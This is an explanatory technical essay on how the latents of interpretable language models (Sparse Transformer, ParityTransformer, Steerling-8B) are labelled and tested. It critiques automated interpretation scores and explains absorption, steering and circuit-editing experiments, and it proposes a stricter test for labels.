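The latents of a codebook layer, a Sparse Transformer or a ParityTransformer have no labels after training. Labeling a latent means finding out when it is active and describing what those occasions have in common. The 1.3-billion-parameter ParityTransformer has 32,768 latents before each of its 24 MLPs, and most need two labels, one for positive and one for negative activations. That makes about 1.6 million labels, so language models have to write nearly all of them. For Steerling-8B, Guide Labs wrote the labels first and then trained latents to match them.

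### From activations to a score

Korznikov and colleagues used a typical procedure on their Sparse Transformer. For each of 100 randomly chosen neurons, they collected the passages that activated it most strongly. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, read these passages and wrote a description of the neuron. Using only that description, it then had to decide which of 20 new passages activated the neuron. Ten of them did, so guessing would be right half the time. The automated interpretation score is the average share of correct answers.

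A code in a codebook layer is either active or not, so its activations cannot be ranked by strength. Tamkin and colleagues instead look at many passages that activate the code. A code that is mostly active around "candle", "matches" and "lighters", for example, may have something to do with fire. The labeller needs to see the surrounding text as well as the active word. In Tamkin and colleagues' model of children's stories, a code for fighting might be active on "the" but not on "quarrel" right next to it. They suspect that the network stores information at nearby tokens and retrieves it through attention.

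*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) surveys 138 studies and grades the evidence for a label. Selected examples on which the latent is active are weak evidence. Correct predictions of the latent's activity on new text, including text where it is inactive, are moderate evidence. Stronger evidence comes from testing hard negatives, which are passages that resemble those the label describes but shouldn't activate the latent, and from checking that the label doesn't fit similar latents equally well. By this standard, the test that Korznikov and colleagues used provides moderate evidence.

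### A good score for a poor label

An invented example shows how much such a test can miss. A latent has the label "months of the year", and a test text of 100,000 tokens contains 100 names of months. The latent is active on 200 tokens:

| Activation | Average strength | Active tokens | Months among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 9 | 20 | 20 |
| Medium | 6 | 40 | 30 |
| Weak | 1 | 140 | 30 |

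Anyone who reads the 20 strongest examples will see only months. The weaker ones include days of the week, seasons and the verb "may". Precision is the share of active tokens that fit the label, and recall is the share of tokens fitting the label on which the latent is active:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{80}{200} = 40\%, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{80}{100} = 80\%$$

Korznikov and colleagues sample the ten active passages in proportion to activation strength. In this example, the chance that a sampled passage fits the label is

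$$\frac{(20 \times 9) \times 1 + (40 \times 6) \times \tfrac{30}{40} + (140 \times 1) \times \tfrac{30}{140}}{20 \times 9 + 40 \times 6 + 140 \times 1} = \frac{390}{560} \approx 0.70$$

A judge who applies the label perfectly will therefore be right on 70% of the active passages. The judge will also be right on almost all the silent ones, because only 20 of the 99,800 silent tokens are months. The score is about 0.85, even though the label is wrong for most of the tokens on which the latent is active. If the test sampled all active tokens equally, the score would be 0.70. Weighting by strength is defensible because strong activations usually matter more to the output, but the resulting score does not estimate precision.

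The score is even less sensitive to recall. If the text contained 800 mentions of months instead of 100, and the latent were still active on only 80 of them, recall would be 10%, but the score would fall only from 0.848 to 0.845, because ten randomly chosen silent passages would still rarely include a month. To detect the low recall, a tester would have to search the text for mentions of months and check whether the latent is active on them.

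High recall can be just as uninformative if a latent is active very often. A latent that is active on 90% of all tokens will be active on about 90% of the tokens that name months, even if it has nothing to do with months. In a one-layer codebook model, Tamkin and colleagues found that a few codes were active extremely often and many hardly ever. The passages that activate a frequent code may have little in common, but a labeller who sees only a dozen of them can easily find a pattern that is not there.

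### Latents that are silent when their label applies

Low recall has a systematic cause called absorption, in which a specialised latent takes over part of a more general one's job. Suppose the activation vector is $(1, 0)$ for texts about cats and other animals, and $(1, 1)$ for texts about dogs. The first coordinate represents "animal", and the second represents whatever is specific to dogs. Two sets of latents can reconstruct these vectors exactly:

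| | Direction of latent A | Direction of latent B | Active on cats | Active on dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without absorption | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | A | A and B |
| With absorption | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | A | B |

The second set uses only one latent for a text about dogs, so training that rewards sparsity favours it. Latent A then looks like an "animals" latent, but it doesn't activate on texts about dogs, and its strongest activations don't reveal this exception. If a fifth of the animal texts are about dogs, the label "animals" has 100% precision and 80% recall.

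Putting these latents in the model's path would not prevent absorption. The later layers receive $(1, 1)$ for a dog with either set of latents, so the model can make the same predictions, and the formal guarantee holds in both cases. But someone who sees that the "animals" latent is inactive may wrongly conclude that the model isn't treating the dog as an animal.

Splitting, in which several latents each cover part of one concept, also lowers recall. One latent might be active on months in dates and another on months in stories, so each has high precision for "months" but misses many of them. A narrower label fixes this if the labeller notices the pattern, but the exceptions that absorption creates can be hard to guess. Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude that, because of both effects, an inactive latent does not show that the information is absent.

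Latents can also merge things that a person would keep apart. In the finite-state model of Tamkin and colleagues, most codes in the first MLP layers are pure, meaning they are active on a single state or a single combination of state and digit. Purity declines in later layers, where several states often share a code. States that share a code tend to have much more similar next-token probabilities than random pairs of states do, so the grouping makes sense as preparation for predicting the next token, even though it looks arbitrary to someone who examines only the input.

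A good label for such a code would describe what the code contributes to the output. Lamsiyah and colleagues distinguish these output-oriented descriptions from input-oriented ones, which predict what activates a latent. Automated interpretation scores usually test only the input-oriented kind.

In the ParityTransformer, a label can also fail because latents can be either positive or negative. If a latent is strongly positive on recipes and strongly negative on court cases, a labeller who sees only its strongest positive activations will label it "recipes", which is wrong whenever the latent is negative. Mack and colleagues therefore label the two signs separately.

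### How in-path layers score

The main results for in-path layers use different tests and different comparisons:

| In-path latents | Compared with | Measure | In-path | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse Transformer neurons | Neurons of a dense model with the same loss | Automated interpretation | 0.866 | 0.605 |
| Sparse Transformer neurons | Neurons of a dense model with the same width | Automated interpretation | 0.866 | 0.667 |
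| Codes for states in the finite-state model | Best single neuron for each state | Precision | 97.1% | 70.5% |
| ParityTransformer latents | TopK SAE on a dense model | Automated interpretation | 0.796 | 0.859 |
| ParityTransformer latents | Matryoshka SAE on a dense model | Automated interpretation | 0.796 | 0.891 |

Korznikov and colleagues report a 43% improvement over the dense model with the same loss. The sparse neurons' margin above 0.5, the score expected from guessing, is three and a half times the dense model's. The dense model of equal width scores only 0.667, so most of the improvement comes from sparsity rather than from having more neurons. Sparsity probably helps partly because TopK removes many weak activations, where labels tend to fail. Korznikov and colleagues also examined 20 random neurons by hand, at several levels of activation, and found a specific concept for each.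 One responds to planning verbs such as "brainstorm", another to the moral at the end of a story.

Tamkin and colleagues know the correct state at every position in the finite-state model, so their result doesn't rely on a language model's judgement. They used each state code as a classifier that predicts its state whenever the code is active. They compared each code with the neuron that identifies the same state most precisely when its threshold is set to give the same recall. The 97.1% is therefore a reliable measure of precision, but it doesn't measure how often a state occurs without its code being active.

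Tamkin and colleagues ran a similar test on ordinary text, using search patterns in place of known states. For a code that seemed to be active on years beginning with 2, the pattern was any four-digit number starting with 2. The codes' average precision was over 30% higher than that of the best neurons. However, the researchers had selected codes that already appeared to have simple patterns, so the result doesn't describe a typical code.

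These first two comparisons are with ordinary neurons, which are known to be hard to label. Post-hoc SAEs are a stronger baseline. The ParityTransformer scored 0.796, below both a TopK SAE fitted to the dense model (0.859) and a Matryoshka SAE (0.891). A Matryoshka SAE trains nested groups of latents, from small to large, each to reconstruct the activation on its own. The Sparse Transformer's 0.866 is not comparable with any of these scores because that model is much smaller and was trained only on children's stories.

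Whether a model uses a latent is therefore a separate question from how easily people can label it. The SAEs' latents got better labels than the ParityTransformer's, even though the ParityTransformer's MLPs compute from its latents and the dense model doesn't use its SAEs. An SAE only has to describe activations, so its training can favour patterns that are easy to describe, whereas an in-path latent also has to be useful to the layers that read it. Mack and colleagues also found that adding a reconstruction loss to the ParityTransformer improved its automated interpretation scores, although its latents were in the model's path with or without that loss.

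The ParityTransformer did better on other tests. In sparse probing, which measures how well a classifier can detect a known property from only a few latents, it scored 0.802, compared with 0.786 for the TopK SAE and 0.769 for the Matryoshka SAE. It also had almost no absorption, less than either SAE.

The fixed directions may explain the low absorption. In the dog example, latent B absorbed "animal" by changing its direction from $(0, 1)$ to $(1, 1)$. The ParityTransformer's directions cannot change during training, and any two are nearly at right angles. This rules out that form of absorption, but a latent could still be inactive for other reasons, such as the encoder never scoring it. A benchmark that identifies absorption from the latents' directions could miss those cases.

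### Good scores without any learning

Two studies give reason to doubt what these scores measure. In *Automated interpretability metrics do not distinguish trained and random transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues fitted SAEs to transformers with random weights. According to Mack and colleagues, the automated interpretation scores came close to those for trained models. Lamsiyah and colleagues say more cautiously that average scores were similar in several of the settings tested.

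Labels for a random network's latents can score highly because the network still receives ordinary text. The word "candle" enters it as the same vector each time, and some trace of that vector survives in later layers. An SAE can learn a latent that responds to this trace, and "the word 'candle'" will then be an accurate label. The high score doesn't show that the network has learned anything about candles.

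*Sanity checks for sparse autoencoders* (2026), by Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, randomises the SAE instead of the model. Its baselines replace either the latents' directions or their activation patterns with noise. According to Mack and colleagues' summary, these baselines matched fully trained SAEs on automated interpretation, sparse probing and causal editing. A good score on these tests is therefore weak evidence that an SAE's training has found the directions the model uses.

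Part of this criticism does not apply to in-path layers, because showing that the model uses their latents does not require an interpretation score. Random directions are not a problem for the ParityTransformer either, because its directions are arbitrary until the model learns to compute with them.

However, the criticism still applies to claims about what the latents learned in training. A Sparse Transformer with random weights would also have eight active neurons per token in each MLP, and some of those neurons might be easy to label because they respond to a few particular words. The comparison with trained dense models doesn't rule this out. Scoring the same architecture before training would be a better control. If the untrained version scored 0.6, most of the 0.866 would reflect learning, and if it scored 0.8, very little would. Korznikov and colleagues have released snapshots from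 every tenth of training, so others could also measure when the score rises. The same control would help interpret the ParityTransformer's 0.796.

A latent can also be real and score well without being very interesting. In the Sparse Transformer, some first-layer neurons in the circuit for "eat" are active on single words such as "for" and "something". These neurons are easy to label and their labels are probably right, but the labels describe the input rather than anything the model has computed from it. A score averaged over all layers combines these neurons with later ones that may be harder to label.

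### Labels written before training

Steerling's labels come from Atlas, which Madsen and colleagues built in three stages.

1. They divided 6.6 million documents into 44 million chunks of roughly 150 to 256 tokens. A language model, Mistral-Small-3.1, gave each chunk 10 to 15 free-form tags on average, which produced about 14 million different tags.
2. They grouped the tags by similarity of meaning into 80,000 clusters and discarded about 17,000 incoherent ones. Mistral wrote a short name and a one-sentence description for each of the rest, and they then merged near-duplicates.
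3. They trained a smaller model to assign the resulting labels to new text, then ran it on 11 billion chunks, or about 1.5 trillion tokens.

The final list has 33,732 labels. About 33,600 are for content, and the rest are for tone, references to demographic groups, and matters relevant to alignment.

If the labels are fixed in advance, nobody has to guess afterwards what a latent represents, but an annotation error can become a training target. Mistral rated how well the labels fit their chunks from 1 to 5. The labels derived from its own tags averaged 3.50, and those that the smaller model assigned to held-out chunks averaged 2.94. A 3 means "moderately present" and a 2 means only a tangential connection, but Madsen and colleagues count any rating of at least 2 as a success. Human ratings on small samples were about 0.4 points higher than Mistral's, so Mistral apparently did not overrate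 its own labels.

Because each label covers a whole chunk, Steerling's training combines a latent's activations $k_t$ at all the chunk's masked tokens before comparing them with the label:

$$k^{\text{chunk}} = 1 - \prod_t (1 - k_t)$$

This value is close to 1 if the latent is strongly active on even one token, so training does not penalize a "sports" latent that is active on "the" and inactive on "goalkeeper". Many weak activations can also add up. An activation of only 0.03 at each of 100 masked tokens gives a combined value of $1 - 0.97^{100} \approx 0.95$. A latent can therefore match its label for the chunk without identifying any word related to that label.

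Missing labels create another problem. Atlas records which concepts are present but never confirms that one is absent. Madsen and colleagues account for this when they train the annotator, using a loss that does not treat every missing label as a "no". But Steerling's own concept loss is an ordinary cross-entropy over all labels:

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_c \Big[y_c \log k_c^{\text{chunk}} + (1 - y_c)\log\big(1 - k_c^{\text{chunk}}\big)\Big]$$

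If concept $c$ has no label on a chunk, $y_c$ is 0, and the second term penalises the latent for being active. Suppose the annotator labels a passage "gradient clipping" but omits "machine learning", perhaps because it has reached the limit on labels per chunk. Training then pushes the "machine learning" latent to be inactive on a passage about machine learning. This looks like absorption, but it comes from the annotations rather than from a reward for sparsity.

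### Can people recognise the concepts?

A language model can give a convincing name to a meaningless cluster, and another language model may then approve it. Madsen and colleagues tested for this with human annotators. For each of 100 concepts, they listed the words that are unusually common in chunks with that label, using

$$\text{lift}(w, c) = \frac{P(w \mid c)}{P(w)}$$

If "goalkeeper" makes up 2 in 1,000 words in chunks labelled "football" but only 1 in 100,000 words overall, its lift is 200. A word like "the" has a lift of about 1.

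In the first phase, nine annotators saw only these words, wrote their own names for the concepts, and rated whether the words formed a recognisable concept. They rated the words 4 or 5 in 55% of cases and called them incoherent or noisy in 17%. This is a stricter test than asking people to approve a name they have just read.

In the second phase, eight annotators rated several possible names for the same word lists without knowing where each name came from. The ratings covered 34 concepts:

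| Source of the name | Average rating (out of 5) |
|---|---|
| Atlas | 3.98 |
| Another annotator | 3.50 |
| A different concept with a similar label | 2.72 |
| A neighbouring concept in a library classification | 2.08 |
| Deliberately generic filler | 1.62 |

The clear gap between the Atlas names and the wrong ones is good evidence that raters were not accepting anything plausible. The advantage over human-written names means less, because annotators had only the word list, while Mistral had seen 50 to 100 tags from the cluster. Madsen and colleagues describe the study as a pilot validation of their concept-naming method and don't claim that it validates every label in the library.

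### Does the latent match its label?

The human study compared names with words from annotated text and didn't involve any of Steerling's latents. It therefore didn't test the interpretation condition for a faithful explanation, which requires the label to describe what the model's own variable encodes. The names could all be perfectly recognisable and still be attached to the wrong latents.

Madsen and colleagues measure the match in two ways. The first is the concept loss on held-out text, which compares a latent's activations with the annotator's labels. For Steerling, it is 0.002. This looks very low, but the loss is an average over 33,732 labels, nearly all of which are absent from any given chunk. In the held-out evaluation of the annotator, there were about eight labels per chunk. A model that ignored the text and always gave every label the same probability, $p = 8.3 / 33{,}732 \approx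 0.00025$, would have a loss of about

$$p \ln\frac{1}{p} + p \approx 0.0023$$

The reported figure therefore doesn't show how well the latents match their labels, because a model with no ability to recognise concepts would get a similar figure. But the loss falls as models get larger, so the latents probably do learn something about the concepts. Measuring each latent's precision and recall on passages that people have checked would reveal much more.

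The second measure, known concept alignment, tests a latent's effect on the output. Madsen and colleagues multiply the latent's direction by the output matrix to find the tokens whose logits it raises most, and Mistral rates how well these tokens fit the label. The training objectives don't directly reward such a match, so a high rating is more informative than a low concept loss. Steerling's latents averaged 3.77 out of 5, where 3 means that the tokens fit partially but include significant off-topic items, and 4 means that they mostly fit, with minor noise.

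This measure tests which tokens a latent promotes, but not when the latent is active. A latent could raise the logits of "goalkeeper" and "penalty" and still be active on half the passages about cooking. The judge also sees the correct label next to the tokens, with no wrong labels to compare it with. In the human study, similar but wrong names still averaged 2.72, so the 3.77 needs a comparable baseline. Shuffling the labels among the latents and repeating the ratings would provide one. If the average fell to about 1, the original rating would be strong evidence that the latents' directions match their labels.

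## What editing the latents shows

Researchers change a latent's value during a run and compare the output with that of an unedited run. With an in-path bottleneck this is a clean experiment, because the later computation uses the edited value. But researchers can use an edit to answer three different questions. Suppose a latent is labeled "sports", and a researcher doubles its value while the model continues a news story.

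- *Influence*: does the latent affect the output? It does if any probability changes.
- *Size*: does the explanation predict how large the effect is? The researcher might predict that the logit for "plays" will rise by 3, then check.
- *Kind*: does the label predict what sort of effect it is? The story should move towards sports and not towards some other subject.

### Why influence says little about the label

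An observation supports a latent's label only if it would be less likely under a wrong label. Finding that an edit to the latent changes the output rarely meets this standard. If later layers compute from the latent, editing it will usually change the output whether its label is right, wrong or missing. A large enough change to the activations in a random direction also changes the output.

Predicting the size of an effect is harder, but it doesn't involve the label either. In Steerling-8B, the prediction comes from a latent's direction and the output matrix, and it would be just as exact for a random direction.

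To suppress a concept in Steerling, Madsen and colleagues first considered subtracting its direction's contribution from every logit. For the label "academic and commercial publishing", this lowers the logits of publishing words, as expected. It also raises the logits of unrelated tokens such as "problem" and "breakpoints", because their output weights point away from the concept's direction. The linear formula gives the exact size of both effects, but nobody would predict the second kind of effect from the label. Guide Labs therefore subtracts only the positive contributions. This produces better text, but the label still describes only part of what the direction does.

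Testing what kind of effect an edit has requires a prediction about the output's content. Tamkin and colleagues could make such a prediction when they swapped codes in their finite-state model, because they knew which states could follow the target state.

### Flipping answers with a few edits

Mack and colleagues compared edits in the 1.3-billion-parameter ParityTransformer with edits through post-hoc SAEs on a dense model of the same shape. They adapted a protocol that Makelov, Lange and Nanda proposed in 2024, and used three tasks for which earlier researchers had already traced the mechanism in other models:

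| Task | Example prompt | The edited model should prefer | Pairs of prompts | Layer edited, ParityTransformer | Layer edited, dense model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" | A new name, such as "Alice", over "John" | 200 | 11 | 11 |
| Gendered pronouns | "The nurse said that" | "he" over "she" | 100 | 6 | 1 |
| Greater-than | "The war lasted from 1732 to 17" | A digit that fits another starting year | 17–23 | 10 | 1 |

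Each pair has a source prompt, which the model reads, and a target prompt, which would lead to the other answer. The procedure encodes the activation vectors of both prompts into latents. It then tries every allowed change to a single source latent and keeps the one that brings the decoded vector closest to the target's activation vector. After one, two or four edits, it writes the decoded vector into the residual stream at the last token, and the later layers run as usual.

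On all three tasks, flipping the answer took fewer edits with the ParityTransformer than with any of four kinds of SAE. The advantage was smallest on the indirect-object task. Mack and colleagues suggest this is because that task depends mostly on attention, while their bottleneck is only on the MLPs.

The choice of layers could also explain the advantage. To pick each model's layer, Mack and colleagues replaced a component's output at every token (the MLP's for pronouns and greater-than, attention's for indirect objects), but they made the edits only at the last token. In "The nurse said that", much of the information about the occupation is probably still at "nurse" in layer 1 of the dense model, and later attention layers can read it from there after the edit. By layer 6 of the ParityTransformer, more of that information may have reached the last token. The advantage was smallest on the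 one task where both models were edited at the same layer (11). Editing both models at several matching depths would show which explanation is right.

An edit can also change more in the ParityTransformer than in an SAE. One ParityTransformer edit can replace an active latent with a latent from the target prompt. An SAE edit changes the value of a single latent, so the same replacement takes two edits, one to remove the old latent and one to add the new one. This difference could account for part of the ParityTransformer's advantage at a given number of edits.

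A useful control would overwrite the residual stream with the decoded vector without editing the latents, since this alone could change some answers. Because success means that the model ranks one token above another, even a badly damaged vector would sometimes succeed. The greater-than results are also imprecise. With 20 pairs, a success rate of 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 22 percentage points.

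The experiment tests how efficiently a few latents can turn one activation vector into another. The edited vector enters the residual stream after the MLP, so the MLP in that layer never receives the edited latents. The experiment therefore doesn't directly test what makes the ParityTransformer different, which is that its MLPs compute from the latents.

The procedure selects latents by distance, separately for each pair of prompts. It doesn't use their labels, so it would select the same latents if every label were wrong. The results are evidence that the latents influence the network, and perhaps that they provide a convenient set of directions for controlling it, but they don't show that a person could have picked the right latents by reading the labels.

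### Steering the ParityTransformer

Mack and colleagues tested whether editing latents could steer free-form text towards 100 broad concepts, such as "religion", "space" and "war". For each concept, they collected texts with and without it and selected the latents whose average activation differed most between the two sets. They then strengthened those latents while the model continued 30 openings from news stories. GPT-4o-mini rated each continuation for the concept and for fluency, each on a scale from 0 to 2.

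Steering comes closer than the greedy edits to testing what kind of thing a latent represents, because the researchers choose latents that are active on a subject and then check whether those latents also promote it. The ParityTransformer reached an average concept score of about 0.23, compared with about 0.18 for SAE steering in the dense model. Its text also stayed fluent at higher steering strengths.

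Both concept scores are low. The judge's instructions assign 0.5 to "very subtle hints", so a model would average 0.23 if 46% of its texts contained such hints and the rest showed no trace of the concept. The instructions also allow the text to drift towards related subjects as long as the target concept is present, so the score doesn't measure how specific the effect is.

Mack and colleagues also steered the two models differently. They steered the ParityTransformer at every layer and the dense model only at layer 12, because early experiments had shown that each worked best that way. They think that later bottlenecks in the ParityTransformer filter out the unnatural part of an edit, which would explain the better fluency. The same filtering might also remove some of the intended effect, which could be why the model needs steering at many layers.

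### Small circuits in the Sparse Transformer

Edits can also identify circuits, such as the small sets of MLP neurons that Korznikov and colleagues found in their Sparse Transformer. They ranked neurons by their effect on the probability of the predicted word, then searched for the best combinations. They scored each circuit with two ratios:

$$F = \frac{P_{\text{circuit}}}{P_{\text{full}}}, \qquad C = \frac{P_{\text{ablated}}}{P_{\text{full}}}$$

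Here $P_{\text{full}}$ is the word's probability in the intact model. $P_{\text{circuit}}$ is its probability when every MLP neuron outside the circuit is set to zero, and $P_{\text{ablated}}$ is its probability when only the circuit's neurons are set to zero. Both ablations leave attention intact. $F$ is the circuit's *faithfulness*, which should be near 1. The term is narrower here than in the five conditions for a faithful explanation. $C$ is the circuit's *completeness*, which, despite the name, should be near 0.

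In these terms, the 11-neuron circuit for "eat" has a faithfulness of about 0.95, and 14 of the 15 further prompts reach that level within 50 neurons (median 12). The results vary a lot between prompts:

| Predicted word | Neurons needed for $F \ge 0.95$ | $C$ at that size |
|---|---|---|
| "better" | 10 | 0.04 |
| "eat" | 11 | 0.20 |
| "treasure" | 12 | 0.61 |
| "mirror" | 3 | 0.91 |
| "door" | 49 | 0.02 |
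| "paper" | More than 50 | – |

Three neurons are enough to predict "mirror" after "She brushed her hair and looked in the", but removing them leaves 91% of the word's probability. An explanation that cites only these neurons would describe only one of the model's ways to reach the answer. Korznikov and colleagues attribute such cases to redundant pathways. These could run through other neurons or through attention, which the experiment does not remove.

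Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use a version of the two scores that takes this into account. They subtract a baseline, $m(\varnothing)$, which is the result with every unit of the kind under study ablated:

$$F_{\text{norm}} = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\text{full}) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Suppose the full model gives a word a probability of 0.98, a circuit gives it 0.93, and attention alone gives it 0.60. The simple ratio of circuit to full model is 0.95, but the normalised score, which first subtracts the attention-only baseline from both, is $0.33/0.38 \approx 0.87$. If attention alone gave 0.90, the normalised score would be 0.38. Korznikov and colleagues don't subtract such a baseline.

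The random control has a related weakness. Zeroing 11 random neurons left the probability of "eat" at 99.8% of its original value. The model has 40,960 MLP neurons, but at most 40 are active at each token, or about 400 over a ten-word prompt. If the random neurons came from the whole model, on average about 0.1 of the 11 would be active on the prompt, and zeroing an inactive neuron changes nothing. Drawing the 11 from neurons that are active on the prompt would be a much harder test.

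Small circuits also exist in models without a sparse layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, a dense model, Arora and colleagues found that about 200 MLP neurons were enough for nearly perfect normalised scores on subject-verb agreement. That is many more than 12, but the model is far larger and each circuit had to work on a set of sentences instead of a single prompt. A small circuit alone is therefore not evidence that a model was built to be interpretable.

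In one case, Korznikov and colleagues go beyond showing influence. The circuit for "eat" includes a neuron that they associate with hunger. When they forced its activation to a strongly negative value (−5×), the probabilities of "eat", "eating" and "ate" dropped sharply, while those of unrelated verbs such as "spin" and "wonder" rose. This fits the label, but they had selected the circuit's neurons for their effect on "eat", so part of the result was already likely. A prediction about other sentences, where hunger should lead to a word such as "kitchen", would be more convincing.

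### Steerling's steering acts before the concept module

Guide Labs presents steering as a direct benefit of Steerling's concept module. To steer towards concept $c$, Madsen and colleagues scale its direction $K_c$ to length 1 and add it to the hidden state at every masked position, at every layer from a chosen depth onwards:

$$h^{(l)} \leftarrow h^{(l)} + \gamma\,\frac{K_c}{\lVert K_c \rVert}$$

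Each concept has its own strength $\gamma$, chosen so that the largest increase its direction can cause in any token's logit is the same for all concepts.

All these additions happen before the concept module. They can affect the output by changing the latent for $c$, by changing other latents, or through the remainder term. Since deleting the finished module would leave the outputs unchanged, steering would work equally well with only the list of directions. Successful steering therefore shows that a direction is useful for control, but not that the latent's own activation contributes to the effect.

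In the first results on the pretrained model, the latent stayed near zero at every steering strength for roughly a third of concepts. Madsen and colleagues explain that the model's training had never included adding a latent's direction. They then trained it with these additions in four short phases, using two extra losses. One rewards the latent for becoming active when its direction is added, and the other rewards the model for predicting words that are unusually common in text with that concept's label.

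They measured steering on 72 random concepts. Mistral-Small-3.1 rated each text for the concept and for quality, each from 0 to 2. They combined the two ratings with a harmonic mean, which is low if either rating is low.

| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, no steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Pretrained, label and description in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
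| Pretrained, steered | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Short mid-training test without steering phases, steered | 1.208 | 0.989 | 1.088 |
| Short mid-training test with steering phases, steered | 1.244 | 1.139 | 1.189 |
| Final mid-trained model, steered | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Steering produced more of the concept than prompting did in the pretrained model, but the text it produced was much worse. Prompting had the better harmonic mean, slightly higher even than the final steered model's. The two short tests suggest that the steering phases mostly improved quality. The concept score had already risen to 1.208 without them.

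The results from the pretrained model are the best evidence about the labels. No training objective had yet rewarded the model for, for example, writing about sports when someone added the "sports" direction, but the average concept score still rose from 0.033 to 1.072. Many directions must therefore promote text that fits their labels. The same result is weaker evidence after the steering phases, because the model has by then learned to respond to each direction with words that fit its label. If training had paired the "sports" direction with cooking words, adding that direction would probably produce text about cooking.

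*Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026), an earlier post from Guide Labs, reports a similar test with 100 concepts and 20 prompts for each. Steering raised the concept score from 0.015 to 0.783 and lowered quality from 1.633 to 1.371. The post also describes an edit inside the module that removes one concept's contribution before it reaches the output. This edit isolates the module's own variables much better, but Nguyen gives only one example of it, about a landlord who keeps a deposit, and reports measurements only for steering towards a concept.

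### Edits outside the range of training

For latents, Madsen and colleagues take the validity condition to mean that an edited latent must stay within its normal range of values. By this standard, the strongly negative value for the hunger neuron is not a valid edit. ReLU prevents the neuron from being negative, so later layers were not trained on negative values from it. Setting the neuron to zero would be valid, since zero is its value on most tokens.

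An edit can give every neuron a typical value and still produce an atypical combination. Korznikov and colleagues set every neuron outside an 11-neuron circuit to zero, a value each of those neurons often has. But in training, each MLP could add the directions of up to eight neurons at every token. With only 11 neurons left in the whole model, most MLPs probably add nothing at most tokens, which may never have happened in training. Arora and colleagues reduce this problem by setting neurons to their average values over a dataset instead of zero, though a combination of averages may not be typical either.

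Staying in range doesn't make an edit's effect predictable. Exact prediction needs a linear path from the latent to the output, as in Steerling's last step. In the ParityTransformer, the latents feed into an MLP, which isn't linear. Suppose a latent has the value $z = 3$ and a later neuron computes $\max(0, z - 1)$, which gives 2. At $z = 3$, the neuron's output rises by 1 for every unit of $z$, so a linear explanation predicts that the output will fall by 3 when $z$ is set to zero. It falls by only 2, because the output can't go below zero. For a smaller edit, from 3 to 2, the linear prediction is correct.

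Even in Steerling, only the logits at one step can be predicted exactly, and only for edits inside the module. Nguyen claims that such edits have "predictable effects" because each logit is an explicit function of the concept activations. This is true of the logits, but once an edit changes which token the model chooses, that token becomes part of the context for later steps, and the rest of the text can change in ways the function doesn't cover. When the edit is a direction added many layers earlier, the function doesn't predict even the first logits.

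### A test that could count for a label

The experiments above each lack something that a test of a label needs, but a researcher could combine their methods in one design:

1. *Write the label first.* Use one set of texts to write it, and don't change it afterwards.
2. *Predict the effect on unseen texts.* For "sports", list words whose logits should rise when the latent gets stronger, such as "match" and "coach". Also choose texts on which the edit should have little effect, for example because the next word is already certain.
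3. *Edit within the observed range.* If the latent normally lies between 0 and 5, raise it from 2 to 4, not to 50. In a TopK layer, keep the number of active latents the same.
4. *Hold the bypasses fixed.* Keep the remainder term, and anything else that avoids the latents, at its value from the unedited run. Otherwise it could cancel the edit or add to it.
5. *Compare with a wrong label.* Make predictions in the same way for a similar but incorrect label, such as "music", and score both sets without knowing which label is which.

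If $T$ is the list of words for the correct label, $T'$ the list for the wrong one, and $\Delta\ell_y$ the change in the logit of word $y$, a simple score is

$$D = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{y \in T}\Delta\ell_y - \frac{1}{|T'|}\sum_{y \in T'}\Delta\ell_y$$

Suppose the edit raises sports words by 0.8 on average. If music words stay the same, $D$ is 0.8, which supports the label. If music words rise by 0.7, $D$ is 0.1, and "leisure" would probably be a better label. Measuring only sports words would not distinguish the two cases.

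Chance is easy to rule out. If the edit did not tend to favour either list, the correct label would win on about half of the texts, and the probability of it winning on at least 59 of 100 independent texts would be less than 5%.

For each label, Guide Labs has a list of words that are unusually common in text with that label. Steerling was trained to produce exactly those words during its steering phases, so a fair test of editing its latents would need other words or the pretrained version of the model.

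The latents tested should also be a random sample, because hand-picked latents tend to have clear labels. Nobody could run this test on all of the roughly 1.6 million labels that the larger ParityTransformer needs, but a random sample of 200 would estimate the share that pass to within about 7 percentage points.
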